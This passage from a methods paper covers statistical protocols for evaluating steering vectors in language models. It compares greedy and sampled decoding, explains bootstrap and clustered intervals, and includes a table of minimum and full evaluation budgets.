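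A bootstrap avoids the mistake if it draws whole prompts. The program draws 200 prompts at random from the original 200, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the answers to each drawn prompt, under every condition, and recalculates the effect. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The published comparisons lack an interval for the difference between the greedy effect and the sampled effect. The same procedure gives one, because each drawn prompt keeps both its greedy and its sampled answers.

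If the prompts come in groups, the program should draw whole groups. Miller analysed a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages and found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one. The factor of three comes from questions that share a passage, although *evalci* (2026), a Python library for this kind of analysis, attributes it to repeated sampling of the same question. For agents, each group is a task with all its rollouts.

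Greedy decoding doesn't remove the uncertainty either. In Miller's example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across them. The variance of these chances is 1/12 at temperature 1. Greedy decoding turns each chance into 0 or 1, which triples the variance to 1/4. This converts some of the sampling noise into variation between questions, which repeating the same questions can't reduce, and removes the rest. The same happens with steering. If a vector changes the greedy answer on 22% of 200 prompts, half in each direction, the standard error is 0.033, which is larger than the 0.026 from ten sampled answers in the earlier example.

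When the answer is a single token, Miller recommends using the model's probabilities instead of sampled answers. This removes the sampling noise without changing the temperature.

### When greedy decoding is enough

Greedy decoding alone is reasonable for a study of mechanism, because finding which layer or direction produces a behaviour doesn't require estimating how often users will see it. Logit margins can add detail with little extra computation. The study should then limit its conclusions to the mechanism. If removing a direction changes the top token on 40% of prompts, it doesn't follow that removing it would change 40% of sampled replies.

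Greedy decoding also suits regression tests, in which a developer reruns a fixed set of prompts after a software update to check for changes. Greedy text tends to diverge after a tiny change, which makes the test sensitive. The developer needs to run the old version a few times first, because even greedy scores can vary from run to run.

If a service decodes greedily and users cannot change this, the result measured with greedy decoding is the one that applies in deployment. The evaluation should still report an uncertainty interval across prompts.

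A single sampled run per prompt can sometimes also be enough. *What Broke & Why* (2026) defends a result from one seed because it varied by only 1.6 points across a range of temperatures. The paper limits this argument to measurements whose noise the researcher can bound from within a single run, and rejects single seeds for claims that training raised accuracy by 2 points or that a method is stable from run to run. By the same reasoning, if the effects under greedy decoding and at the deployment setting are nearly equal, with narrow intervals for both, testing temperatures in between would add little.

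### A minimum and a full version

The table gives two versions of the protocol for one steering vector in a chat model.

| Item | Minimum | Full |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | One sentence, before the runs | Also the smallest effect that would matter |
| Decoding settings | All | All |
| Rules tested | Greedy and deployment | Greedy and deployment |
| Choosing the strength | Three strengths on 50 separate prompts | Five strengths on 100 separate prompts, under each rule |
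| Strengths reported | One | Five, under each rule |
| Test prompts | 200 | 500 |
| Sampled answers per prompt | 5 | 10 |
| Controls | One random vector, or five if the first has a clear effect | Five random vectors and a written instruction |
| Coherence | Share of unreadable answers | Also knowledge and reasoning tests |
| Intervals | Effect under each rule | Also the difference between the two effects |
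| Rare harms | A statement that the test can't detect them | Chance of at least one failure in k answers |

*A proposed protocol. For an agent, tasks replace prompts and whole rollouts replace answers.*

The minimum version requires about 4,000 answers if the researcher samples two answers per prompt when choosing the strength and the first random vector has no clear effect. With the variances assumed above, its 95% margin for the sampled effect is 6 points, which is narrow enough to confirm a large effect but too wide to distinguish a 3-point gain from no gain. The full version requires about 49,000 answers, with four sampled answers per prompt when choosing the strength and two for each random vector, and its margin is 3.3 points. The tests for knowledge, reasoning and rare harms require additional answers.

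These numbers are feasible for small models. SteerScope needs 70,000 answers to measure concept expression for one typical method on one model, and Larsen collected about as many for the study of refusals. But SteerScope's answers cover 500 concepts, each with its own vector, and running the full version for every vector in such a suite would take too many answers. Bao and colleagues already describe choosing a strength for each vector as computationally demanding, since it takes hundreds of sampled answers. A workable compromise is to run the full version on a few vectors, picked at random before anyone has seen the results, and the minimum on those that support a particular claim.

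For agents and for models that reason at length, each run may cost as much as dozens of chat answers. The best way to save is to test fewer steering strengths and controls. Using fewer tasks would widen every interval, and without the decoding setting used in deployment, the developer would have no figure for what users will get.
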